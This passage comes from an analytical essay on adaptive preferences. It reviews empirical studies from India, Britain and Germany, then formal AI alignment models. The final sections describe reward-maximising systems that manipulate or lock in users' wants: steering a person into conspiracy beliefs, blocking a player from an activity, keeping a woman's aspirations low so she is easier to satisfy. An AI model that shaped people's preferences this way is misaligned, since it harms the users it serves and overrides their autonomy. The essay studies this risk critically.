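*Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* tests Sen's view by comparing richer and poorer people. If deprivation stops people from noticing or reporting illness, the poor should report less of it than the rich. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (Jyani, Prinja and colleagues, 2023), some surveys in India found that wealthier people reported more illness, although poorer Indians die younger, while more recent surveys found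 that the poor reported more.

People may also use the same words differently. Suppose that health runs from 0 to 100 and that a person reports being ill whenever their health *h* is below a personal cut-off *c*:

$$\text{reports being ill}\iff h<c$$

People can differ in the level of health below which they call themselves ill. If a widower's cut-off is 60 and a widow's is 30, and both have health of 50, only he will say he is ill. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* treats such differences in cut-offs as a general obstacle to comparing self-reported health between people, regions or years.

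One remedy is to have everyone judge the same described condition. Jyani and colleagues did this with 2,311 adults in five Indian states. Interviewers asked each person to imagine living for ten years with, say, severe pain and slight difficulty walking. They then offered a shorter life in perfect health and varied its length until the two seemed equally good. Someone who judged six healthy years as good as the ten gave the condition a value of 0.6. Each person valued ten conditions this way.

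The values differed by age, religion, state and type of household, but Jyani and colleagues list no such difference by wealth, education or sex. People who were ill rated the same condition as worse than healthy people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people adapted to illness. Jyani and colleagues conclude that differences in how people value health can't explain the inequalities in reported illness. This is decent evidence against the idea that poor Indians mind bad health less. It doesn't settle the comparison between Kerala and Bihar, because the values differed by state. The exercise was also demanding, and 301 people asked the researchers to leave them out because they hadn't understood it.

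To study whether people notice their own illnesses, rather than how they value imagined ones, researchers have to measure disease themselves. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* does this by comparing what people report with test results for two conditions. A woman who has high blood pressure but says she doesn't is probably unaware of it rather than adapted to it, and an AI health assistant could help her by suggesting a test.

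### Sixteen-year-olds in Britain

Surveys of young people's hopes come closer to Elster's subject. Burchardt (2009), in *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets*, used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in a single week of that year. The cohort has 18,737 members, according to the Nuffield Foundation (2019), but Burchardt analysed only those who had answered the relevant questions, and one of her models has 706 observations.

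In 1986, when the cohort members were sixteen, the survey recorded what education and jobs they wanted. Burchardt ranked the jobs by social class, because higher-class occupations tend to bring better pay and more security. She then checked whether earlier disadvantage predicted lower aims. Her measures of disadvantage included having an unemployed father or a single mother at birth, a lower-class background, poor housing, money problems at home, ill health and low school achievement. Four questions about relationships with other pupils gave a score for how likely someone was to have been bullied.

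Burchardt, quoted in LibreTexts, writes that pupils' aspirations were "conditioned by their socio-economic background and experience". Past deprivation also strongly influenced what pupils did with their opportunities. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education, the more disadvantaged were less likely to do so. Burchardt regards such a systematic pattern as an injustice, and Robeyns agrees.

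The first result covers only pupils who could say what they wanted to become. It leaves out anyone who had given up having aims, which could make adaptation look rarer than it is. The second result could make adaptation look more common than it is. Being able to stay on depended largely on exam results, and a pupil with good results might still have left because the family needed another wage. Khader would call this a trade-off rather than an adaptive preference. Burchardt also notes that some people from working-class backgrounds have their own reasons to value a life without university. And a systematic link needn't be strong, since disadvantaged pupils could aim lower on average while many still aimed high.

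Burchardt argues that to assess someone's freedom, we have to look at the options they had when they formed their goals as well as the options they have when they pursue them. This proposal doesn't depend on how strong the link is. For Asha, it means taking into account the years when the course excluded women.

There is less evidence from poorer countries. The development economist David Clark reviewed it in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (2007) and found that people don't always adapt to poverty. He saw some evidence that those who do adapt in a "far less damaging" way than Sen and Nussbaum feared. His 2009 review found only limited support for the adaptation argument and noted that the evidence is sometimes hard to interpret. So Clark's work counts against assuming that any particular poor person has adapted, but it doesn't show that adaptation is rare.

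### Satisfaction after job loss, disability and poverty

Panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year, can show how quickly satisfaction recovers from a setback. They also partly solve the problem of cut-offs. If someone always gives scores two points lower than other people would, comparing that person only with themselves at other times removes the difference. This doesn't work if misfortune changes how the person uses the scale.

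Clark and Georgellis (2013), in *Back to Baseline in Britain*, followed British people through major life events over eighteen rounds of interviews. On average, people's satisfaction returned quickly and completely to its earlier level after marriage, divorce, the birth of a child or the death of a spouse, but not after they lost their jobs. The results were similar with a twelve-question measure of psychological health, so they don't depend on how people use one satisfaction scale.

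Like unemployment, poverty seems to be harder to adapt to than divorce. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. The researchers examined different causes of poverty, and none explained the lack of recovery.

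Findings on disability conflict. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated in 2008 that disabled people in Britain recovered between 30% and 50% of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. Richard Lucas found little recovery in 2007, using German data and the same British survey. Even a 50% recovery is far from the complete adaptation that Holton's version of the indeterminacy argument requires. But Barnes's work suggests that we shouldn't assume any satisfaction disabled people report is a distortion.

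Studies of income disagree more sharply, and they often look at gains as well as losses. Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, used ten years of British interviews to compare people with the same current income but different income histories. Over the longer period, people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than people whose incomes had been steady, so they seemed to have got used to the extra money. People whose incomes had fallen remained less satisfied. In the short run, people were less satisfied after either a rise or a fall, and Burchardt did not consider this firm evidence of adaptation.

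Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and Macculloch, in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, followed 7,812 people in Germany from 1984 to 2000 and found that they adapted to changes in income within four years, but not to changes in status. *People do not adapt* (2020) used the same German survey up to 2015, along with British data, and found no adaptation to income. Its models jointly estimate the effects of current and past income, both a household's own and other people's. Its additional years of data are a reason to prefer its result, but the disagreement suggests that the answer depends a good deal on the model.

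Burchardt's asymmetry matters more for Sen's argument than the average does. If people get used to gains but not to losses, the rich will be hard to please without the poor being easy to please. That would still distort comparisons, because someone who has grown rich and someone who has stayed in the middle might be equally satisfied, and a system that measured need by satisfaction would treat them alike. Burchardt concludes that satisfaction is a poor basis for judging inequality.

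These results are evidence against the view that people in general soon stop minding poverty. They are weaker evidence about Jayamma, who carried bricks for forty-five years. An adult who becomes poor in Germany can remember not being poor and sees richer people every day, while someone born into deprivation may be unable to make either comparison. Satisfaction is also different from what a person wants. An unemployed man might remain miserable after he stops wanting a job, or become happier while still wanting one.

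### Whether disadvantaged people defend the system

Sen claimed that unequal arrangements often survive because the people they deprive accept them. In 2003, John Jost and colleagues went further, arguing that disadvantaged people may see the system as more legitimate than advantaged people do. According to system justification theory, people want to see their society as fair, which for disadvantaged people conflicts with the wish to think well of themselves and their group. Jost and colleagues argued that defending the system may reduce the discomfort of this conflict.

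*Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) tested whether disadvantaged people see the social system as more legitimate, using data on 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. In most cases the average effect was close to zero or went the other way, with disadvantaged people seeing the system as less legitimate. The theory also suggests that the effect should vary with a country's inequality and civil liberties, but Brandt found at best weak evidence of this. An entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, records the test as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

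The evidence may better support a narrower version of the claim. *The status-legitimacy hypothesis revisited* (2014) proposed that disadvantaged people defend only the particular hierarchy that disadvantages them, and tested this on 6,162 New Zealanders. Later researchers list it among the studies that support the hypothesis. Testing the narrower claim in Asha's town would mean asking women what they think of the rule that kept them off the course, rather than whether they trust the government.

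Brandt's result is a serious problem for the idea that discomfort generally drives deprived people to defend the system, and Elster's account of adaptation relies on a similar discomfort. But Sen's claim assumes much less and is compatible with Brandt's result. Suppose 60% of rich people and 50% of poor people call the system fair. The poor are then more critical than the rich, as Brandt usually found, but half of them accept an arrangement that may be treating them badly. If they would otherwise have protested, their acceptance could help keep the arrangement going.

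### Telling adapted wants from realistic ones

Most of these surveys don't establish why a respondent gives a low rating. For example, three sixteen-year-olds might all rate their interest in university at 3 out of 10. The table gives their hypothetical answers to further questions.

| | Interest in university | Would take a guaranteed, fully paid place | Own estimate of the chance of a place | Highest score they give to anything |
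|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 3 | No | 60% | 10 |
| Lena | 3 | Yes | 10% | 10 |
| Tom | 3 | Yes | 60% | 4 |

Lena wants to go but doesn't expect to get in. Tom gives low scores to everything, but he is about as keen on university as on anything else. Only Dev would turn down a free, guaranteed place, so only he might have adapted. An AI adviser given only the first column would steer all three away from university. So an adviser that mistakes low expectations or cautious scoring for a lack of interest can do the kind of damage Gabriel describes even when nobody's wants have adapted.

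The other columns correspond to designs researchers can use. Asking about a guaranteed place removes the effect of poor odds, but only if pupils believe the guarantee. Researchers can also ask pupils to estimate their chances, then compare those estimates with the outcomes of earlier pupils with similar grades and family incomes. If Lena's estimate of 10% is accurate, she needs better odds, perhaps through a grant or extra teaching, but if it is much too low, telling her so might be enough. Researchers can ask Tom for a ranking instead of a score, or have all the pupils score the same described future.

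Asking people to score a stranger's situation can fail to detect adaptation. A widow in Singur might have called another woman with a constant cough ill but regarded her own cough as just part of being a widow. A researcher who used her judgement of the other woman to correct her report about herself would miss the attitude that worried Sen. The Indian study avoided this problem by asking people to imagine themselves in each condition.

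Dev is the hardest case. He may have stopped wanting university because nobody he knew ever went, or he may just love repairing engines. A single interview can't settle which is true, because adaptation in Elster's sense is a change over time. A cohort study could help if researchers asked pupils whether they wanted to go to university at eleven, before they had learned much about their prospects, and again at sixteen. If working-class children wanted university as much as others at eleven and then lost interest, that would point to adaptation, though they might have lost interest because they found out what university is like.

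Researchers can also compare pupils whose options change with similar pupils whose options don't. Suppose a college opens in Dev's town but not in the next one. Researchers could ask pupils in both towns, before and after it opens, whether they would take a guaranteed, fully paid place somewhere else. If more pupils in Dev's town start to say yes, their better odds can't be the direct reason, because the place in the question was always guaranteed. But colleges tend to open in towns that are already growing, where pupils' hopes might have risen anyway. To rule this out, researchers would have to decide at random who gets the new opportunity, or who hears about it.

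## Experiments that change what people believe is possible

Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up poor, but they can randomly vary what they tell people about the chances of some outcome. If wants adjust to what seems possible, people told that an outcome is likely should find it more desirable than people told that it is unlikely.

### Making an outcome seem more or less likely

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. The short survey opened with a forecast, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. Its five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's election would be for them, from 1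 to 9.

Republicans rated Bush lower when he was forecast to lose, a "sour grapes" response. They also rated Gore higher when he was forecast to win, which Kay and colleagues call a "sweet lemon" response. Democrats rated Gore lower when he was forecast to lose. It is unclear whether they rated Bush higher when he was forecast to win, because the test statistic and p-value printed for that result don't match. People who belonged to neither party didn't reliably change their ratings of either man, perhaps because they cared less who won.

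The forecasts mattered much less than party did. Kay and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply that the forecast explains about 4% of the variation in ratings of Bush after allowing for party, and party explains about 42% after allowing for the forecast.

People who read a forecast that Bush will win also learn that many voters like him, which could itself make him more attractive. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study, in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. The more likely a large change seemed, the more desirable students found it, even if it was a rise. The odds did not affect how they rated small changes.

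Students' average rating was always higher for cuts than for rises. Each student rated only one change, so the study can't show that anyone's ranking of two options flipped. Elster's formal test is for such a flip, and it would take one to mislead an adviser that serves only Asha.

The students had read only one sentence about the odds, and it didn't convince them much. When Kay and colleagues asked 183 other students to rate how likely the change was on a nine-point scale, the average was 4.26 after they read "20%" and 6.00 after they read "80%". Growing up in a town where the course had never admitted a woman would be far more convincing, so the experiment may understate how much people adapt to a long exclusion.

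However, people don't always come to like what is likely. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Compared with students who read only about the experts, those who read that the change was certain liked it more, and those who read that it was probable liked it less (standardised effects of 0.26 and −0.18). Both effects were about 0.4 in size among frequent drivers, and neither appeared among people who rarely drove.

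Laurin and colleagues found the same pattern when they told 258 Americans about a plan to ban phone use while driving, but only when the ban was for the United States. Participants who read about a ban in India didn't react in either direction. This suggests participants weren't simply inferring from the government's decision that the ban was a good idea.

These results partly conflict with the tuition study, where an 80% chance of a fee rise was enough to make it more acceptable. Perhaps people resist losing a freedom more than paying more for something. If certainty matters, women in Asha's town would have dismissed the course most readily while the rule against them seemed permanent, and a rumour that the rule might end could have made them want a place more than ever.

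### Before and after a change takes effect

Real events have higher stakes than made-up forecasts. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's attitudes just before and just after three changes everybody knew were coming.

San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles is one example. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 29 residents answered a survey before the ban and 50 the week after, and that the later group was more positive about the ban. This is weak evidence because the samples were small and the volunteers in each may have differed from the start.

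Laurin also surveyed 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in places such as parks and restaurant patios. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, smokers who answered a second survey before the ban reported the same habits as in the first. Those who answered it after the ban remembered smoking less in the places it covered than they had first reported. Their memories had changed rather than their wants, but this would still matter to an AI system that asked people about their past. If Asha told her adviser that she had never thought much about the course, she might have come to believe this only after giving up on it.

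In the best of the three studies, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after Donald Trump's inauguration. Laurin had published the design and planned analysis in advance. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump's presidency as more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought Trump performed badly at the inauguration. But the ratio doesn't measure how far people's views moved, so it could include people who went from loathing Trump to disliking him without coming to want him as president.

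Laurin thinks people reassure themselves about whatever they are stuck with. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629. People resisted policies such as car bans and vaccination mandates more when governments were planning them than when they were in force. Before a policy takes effect, people think more about what they will lose in the transition than about what society will gain. If that explains the shift, the earlier attitude may be the distorted one. If a company makes an unpopular change to its chatbot, users will probably rate the change more favorably the week after than the week before, and it isn't obvious that either week is the right time to ask them.

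### When a change of preference is only apparent

Elster's account of adaptation draws on cognitive dissonance theory, and much of the evidence for that theory comes from a type of experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank all the items again. The item they chose usually moves up and the one they rejected moves down. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing had changed what people wanted.

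*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) pointed out that the same movement can appear when nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and a later choice gives further information about what they liked all along. Suppose 100 people quickly rank fifteen art prints, and all of them put print A seventh and print B ninth. The table gives invented figures for what they would say if they looked more carefully.

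| | 75 people | 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| Quick ranking | A 7th, B 9th | A 7th, B 9th |
| Careful ranking | A 6th, B 10th | A 10th, B 6th |
| Print they choose | A | B |
| Places the chosen print gains on the other | 2 | 6 |

If all 100 people choose the print they really prefer and then rank the prints carefully, the chosen print gains an average of three places on the rejected one. An experimenter would report a change of preference, even though each person's preferences stayed the same throughout.

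Chen and Risen tested this by having some people choose only after they ranked the prints twice, so the choice couldn't have affected either ranking. In an experiment with 80 people, the chosen print gained 2.20 places when the choice came between the rankings and 1.75 when it came after both. In another, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose, and the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places. That difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06). Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. But the experiments don't depend on the proof, and they show much of the usual effect in people who hadn't yet made the choice.

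Researchers then looked for designs without this flaw. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, for example, people rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, which their existing preferences couldn't have guided, and their ratings still changed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoid the flaw, with 2,191 participants in all, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with no evidence that publication bias explained it. Chen and Risen's experiment with 100 people implies an effect of 0.38, so they may well have found a real change in a sample too small to confirm it.

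Choosing doesn't always have this effect. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large preregistered experiment in which people chose between lotteries for real money. People first compared a lottery with an obviously better or worse alternative, so the researchers could control their choice. When people later compared the same lottery with a new one, they chose it about equally often whether they had picked or rejected it before. But people give up nothing when they take an obviously better lottery, so they may have had nothing to rationalise. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses a failed replication of another dissonance design, in which people argue against their own opinion, and questions that design's reliability.

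This research bears only indirectly on Asha's years of sewing, because choosing something is different from having no alternative. But Chen and Risen's criticism also applies to studies of deprivation. A group of pupils might all rate their interest in university at 7 out of 10 when they are eleven. At sixteen, those about to leave school will probably give lower ratings than those staying on, even if nobody's wants have changed, because leaving partly reveals who was never very keen. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people according to the odds they happened to read about, not what they chose.

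### Widening what seems possible

If people limit what they want to what seems possible, they should want more when more seems possible. India reserves the leadership of some village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studies an area that assigned these positions at random. It uses 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged eleven to fifteen and their parents in 495 villages.

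Parents had higher aspirations for sons than for daughters, and boys had higher aspirations than girls. In villages assigned a woman leader for two election cycles, the gap was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in villages where the position had never been reserved for a woman. These reductions were substantial, but most of the gap remained. For example, if 50% of boys and 40% of girls had hoped to go to college, a 32% reduction would shrink the gap from 10 points to about 7.

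Girls' behaviour changed as well. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that boys in villages without reserved positions were 6% more likely than girls to attend school. This gap disappeared by the second cycle of female leadership. Girls had spent 79 more minutes a day than boys on housework, and this difference fell by 18 minutes.

Beaman and colleagues found that girls aimed higher but found no change in young women's job opportunities, so they concluded that the leaders mattered mainly as role models. However, parents' aspirations for their daughters changed too. A girl whose parents have decided to keep her in school can make plans that would have been pointless before, and she may already have wanted to stay.

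*Policies and interventions to remove gender‐related barriers to girls' school participation* describes an experiment in Zambia where this second explanation seems likely. Researchers taught eighth-grade girls to negotiate, and more of them stayed enrolled, although their attendance and their English and maths didn't improve. The girls may have become better at getting what they already wanted. The same review covers a study of cable television in five Indian states between 2001 and 2003. After cable reached a village, women expressed more egalitarian attitudes and fewer girls dropped out of school. Villages didn't get cable at random, so other changes there might explain some of these results.

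*Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) evaluated an attempt to change attitudes directly, through classroom discussions about gender equality that ran for more than two years in government schools in the Indian state of Haryana. The researchers randomly assigned 314 schools either to hold the discussions or to continue as usual. The programme made pupils' attitudes more favourable to equality by 0.18 standard deviations, and the effect was still there two years after the programme ended. That persistence makes it less likely that pupils had only learned which answers adults wanted, since one would expect that to wear off sooner. Although pupils came to support equality more, girls' own aspirations didn't measurably rise, perhaps because they were already high.

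### Whether the later wants are truer

A randomised experiment can show that having a woman leader caused girls to aim higher, but not that the higher aims are truer or better. As Nussbaum argued about SEWA's videos, that judgement requires a view about what is good for women.

Girls who have seen a woman run the village are better informed in one respect, since they now know that a woman can do the job. But the reservation also changed their actual chances of becoming leaders. In a village that had never had a woman leader, a girl who thought she would never become one was probably right, so we can't treat the girls in the other villages as simply mistaken.

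The experiment shows that girls' lower aspirations are not fixed. An AI tutor that learned from pupils in villages without reserved council leader positions might suggest less ambitious courses to girls, and its developer could correctly say that this matched what girls there wanted. But girls in similar villages with reserved positions wanted more, so the developer needs some other reason to serve the lower aims. It would also need a reason to serve the higher ones, such as the fact that a girl who finishes school can still decide to work at home, while a girl who leaves early has fewer choices.

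### Adults who have been poor for years

Stanford students who read about a possible fee rise have little in common with Jayamma, the brick carrier. Lifelong deprivation could have much larger effects than a laboratory experiment, and effects of a different kind. Kay and colleagues note that people sometimes rebel, and suggest that severe deprivation may limit rationalisation. Laurin and colleagues suspect that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when the restrictions are certain.

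An experiment in rural Ethiopia comes closer to Jayamma's situation. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014), in *The Future in Mind*, invited randomly chosen adults to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had done well in farming or small business. Others watched ordinary entertainment. Six months later, the documentary viewers had somewhat higher aspirations, and their households had made small changes in saving and in spending on children's schooling. This counts against the idea that years of poverty fix what people want, although the average effect was small and many people may not have responded at all.

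Raising people's aims can also do harm. McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang (2022), in *Aspirations and Financial Decisions*, encouraged poor entrepreneurs in the Philippines to aim for more. The entrepreneurs set more ambitious savings goals, but almost all fell far short. Two years later they had saved no more than a comparison group, borrowed less, invested less in their businesses, and felt less in control of their lives. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to frustration, which is also what Elster expected when people hope for more than they can get.

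An AI adviser that told Asha only about the course's most successful graduates could make the same mistake. It would do better to tell her what all the women who enrolled later earned, including those who dropped out.

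## Formal models of systems that optimise current preferences

The experiments suggest that people's wants can change when their prospects do, though often only slightly. Whether an AI system then helps sustain an unjust arrangement depends on how it learns what people want and what it maximises. Computer scientists have studied both questions with small mathematical models. With these models we can derive when a system would entrench Asha's position and see which assumption is responsible, though we can't learn from them what deployed systems do.

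### Mistaking a constraint for a preference

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, write the Boltzmann rule so that it mentions the options explicitly. If *C* is the set of options a person can choose from and *r* is how much they value each one, the probability that they choose *c* is

$$P(c\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

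With β at 1 and two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{piecework})}{P(\text{course})}=r(\text{piecework})-r(\text{course})$$

In a variant of Asha's story, the course comes in monthly units and an app has records of 100 months, in 95 of which she sewed. A learning algorithm that assumes both options were always open will estimate that she values piecework more than the course by ln(95/5), or about 2.9.

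But the course excluded women for the first 90 months. Piecework was then the only member of *C*, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever *r* is, and those months carry no information about her preferences. In the ten months since, she has spent five sewing and five studying, so the right estimate is ln(5/5) = 0, which means she is indifferent between the two.

The error grows with the length of the exclusion. If the course had excluded women for 180 months instead of 90, the estimate that ignores the exclusion would be 3.6. This estimate can also favour the wrong option. If Asha had sewed in only three of the ten open months, her free choices would imply a preference of about 0.8 for the course, but the learner would still estimate a preference of 2.6 for piecework.

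Freedman and colleagues call this kind of mistake choice set misspecification. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper pack, and a robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. They tested the effects of such mistakes in simulations of people crossing grids that contained lava. Each simulated person picked the best route from one set, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. In most trials the mistake did no harm. The worst results came when the best route was missing from the person's set and the robot's set also left out some routes the person did have. In one such case the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long walks, when the person actually disliked both.

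That happens when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Freedman and colleagues explain that this normally doesn't happen if the robot's set includes everything the person could choose, because the person must have rejected something worse. But this protection requires the person to have at least two options, so it fails for people who have only one. During the exclusion Asha had only one, so if she would have preferred the course, the learner observed her "choosing" the worse of two options for 90 months.

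It also means that Freedman and colleagues' advice to err towards assuming a large set of options doesn't suit Asha. Doing so tends to be harmless when the best option really was available to the person, but in her case the mistake is assuming too many options. Their other suggestion, that the system check the set with the person, is better. An app could ask Asha when she was first able to enrol and when she found out, since the peanut shopper example shows that an option nobody notices is effectively unavailable.

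Getting the options right doesn't undo adaptation. In this model the person's true preferences are fixed, and the only danger is misreading them.

Models that assume fixed preferences can also overstate the benefit of offering people fewer options. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an algorithm that cuts a person's options down to a shortlist. In one example, a driver choosing among three routes picks her favourite 90% of the time and sometimes mistakes another route for it. When the algorithm removes that other route, she picks her favourite every time. She benefits, but the model keeps her true ranking fixed, so it cannot represent someone who stops wanting what the shortlist leaves out.

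### Reading preferences from the state of the world

A system can also try to infer people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want". In their example, a robot must cross a room to reach a purple door, and nobody has told it to avoid the vase in its way. Since the vase is still intact after the resident, Alice, has been walking around the room, the robot can infer that she cares about it.

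The algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state $s_0$, and adds up how probable each would be if Alice had the wants θ:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" describes an algorithm that assumes a person has already been acting on their preferences in an environment, then infers which preferences make its present state most probable. In tests on small grids, the algorithm avoided breaking a vase and inferred from a basket containing two apples that the person wanted apples picked.

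Suppose the robot observes a classroom with no women in it. If its model of the town assumes that women can enrol, their absence is evidence that they don't want to, and more years of absence make the evidence stronger. Shah and colleagues found the same effect with the apples. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been at work for 100 steps and had collected only two apples, it inferred that she couldn't care much about them. But if the robot's model includes the rule against women, they would be absent whatever they wanted, so their absence isn't evidence of their preferences.

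Even that correct conclusion can cause harm. In another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about whether she valued it. It gave the vase a weight near zero and sent the robot through it. A system that assumes something has no value because it lacks evidence of that value could give up women's access to the course for a trivial gain elsewhere.

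Shah and colleagues designed the method to avoid accidental damage, and its central assumption is often reasonable for a household robot. They acknowledge that the algorithm needs to know how the environment works, because otherwise it can't tell what people made from what was there anyway. They also expect the inferred preferences to favour the status quo in most cases. But their room has only one resident, while the state of a town reflects the preferences of whoever had the power to shape it. Applied to Asha's town, the same inference might recover the preferences of the contractor and the people who ran the course.

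Later work broadened the method without removing this assumption. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats the present state as one that people chose from all the states they could have reached. Under this model, the classroom is another case of a wrongly assumed choice set. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive search through possible pasts with learned models that simulate backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

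### When the system can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that wants stay fixed. They begin with the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a reward. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule for what happens next is

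$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

so an action can change the person's wants as well as the world.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now want it never to do so, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so. Asha's case is also ambiguous, because she now prefers piecework to the course by 6 to 4, but would prefer the course by 8 to 4 if it had always been open to her.

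Suppose a system advises her for five steps, she follows the advice, and sewing doesn't change her wants. After one step on the course, her wants permanently become those she would have had if it had always been open. The system could add up her scores using *initial reward*, which scores every step by the wants she starts with, or *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the wants she has at that step.

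| | Piecework throughout | Course throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Real-time reward | 5 × 6 = 30 | 4 + (4 × 8) = 36 |
| Real-time reward if the course scores only 5 after the shift | 5 × 6 = 30 | 4 + (4 × 5) = 24 |

A system that maximises initial reward recommends piecework. Asha never takes the course, so she never acquires the wants that would have made her favour it, an outcome called reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining the system may not help. A developer who asks Asha again after five steps will get 6 and 4 again, and may be reassured by the stable answer.

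A system can also lock in preferences more actively. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player enjoys a task more after doing it. The player initially cares about delivering finished dishes but not about handling onions. A robot that maximises the player's initial reward then has a reason to block them from the onions, because they could come to enjoy handling them. An adviser built the same way would have a reason to talk Asha out of a free trial day.

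However, optimising initial reward doesn't always preserve a person's initial preferences. Derek, another of the paper's characters, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

Real-time reward favours the course by 36 to 30, because the system gets credit for satisfying the wants that Asha acquires. But this result depends on how satisfied she becomes. In the last row, she still prefers the course to piecework once she has tried it, by 5 to 4, but she now expects more from life, as Elster's industrial workers did, so she rates the course lower than she used to rate piecework. The system then earns more reward by leaving her aspirations low. It can learn to keep women out of the course without being instructed to, because people who want little are easier to satisfy.

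If the course scores *x* after the shift and the system plans for *H* steps, real-time reward favours the course when

$$4+(H-1)x>6H$$

This holds for any plan longer than two steps when *x* is 8, but never when *x* is 5. Carroll and colleagues generalise the first result. They prove that if a lasting change in someone's wants would raise their long-run average score, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause that change.

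Having the system plan only one step at a time does not necessarily make it safer, because it then recommends piecework to Asha at every step, by 6 to 4. Short plans can also encourage harmful influence. A recommender that looks one click ahead will serve clickbait, because the loss of the user's trust comes later.

### Eight objectives and what each would tell Asha

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table shows how each applies to Asha, assuming that without the system she would keep sewing and her wants would stay the same.

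| Objective | Whose wants count | Main weakness | Advice if the course later scores 8 | Advice if it later scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Asha's at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy | Course | Piecework |
| Final reward | Asha's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores what people objected to earlier | Course | Piecework |
| Initial reward | Asha's at the start | Lock-in | Piecework | Piecework |
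| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people's wants improve | Piecework | Piecework |
| Constrained real-time reward | Asha's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction | Piecework | Piecework |
| Myopic reward | Asha's now, looking one step ahead | Misses later costs and benefits | Piecework | Piecework |
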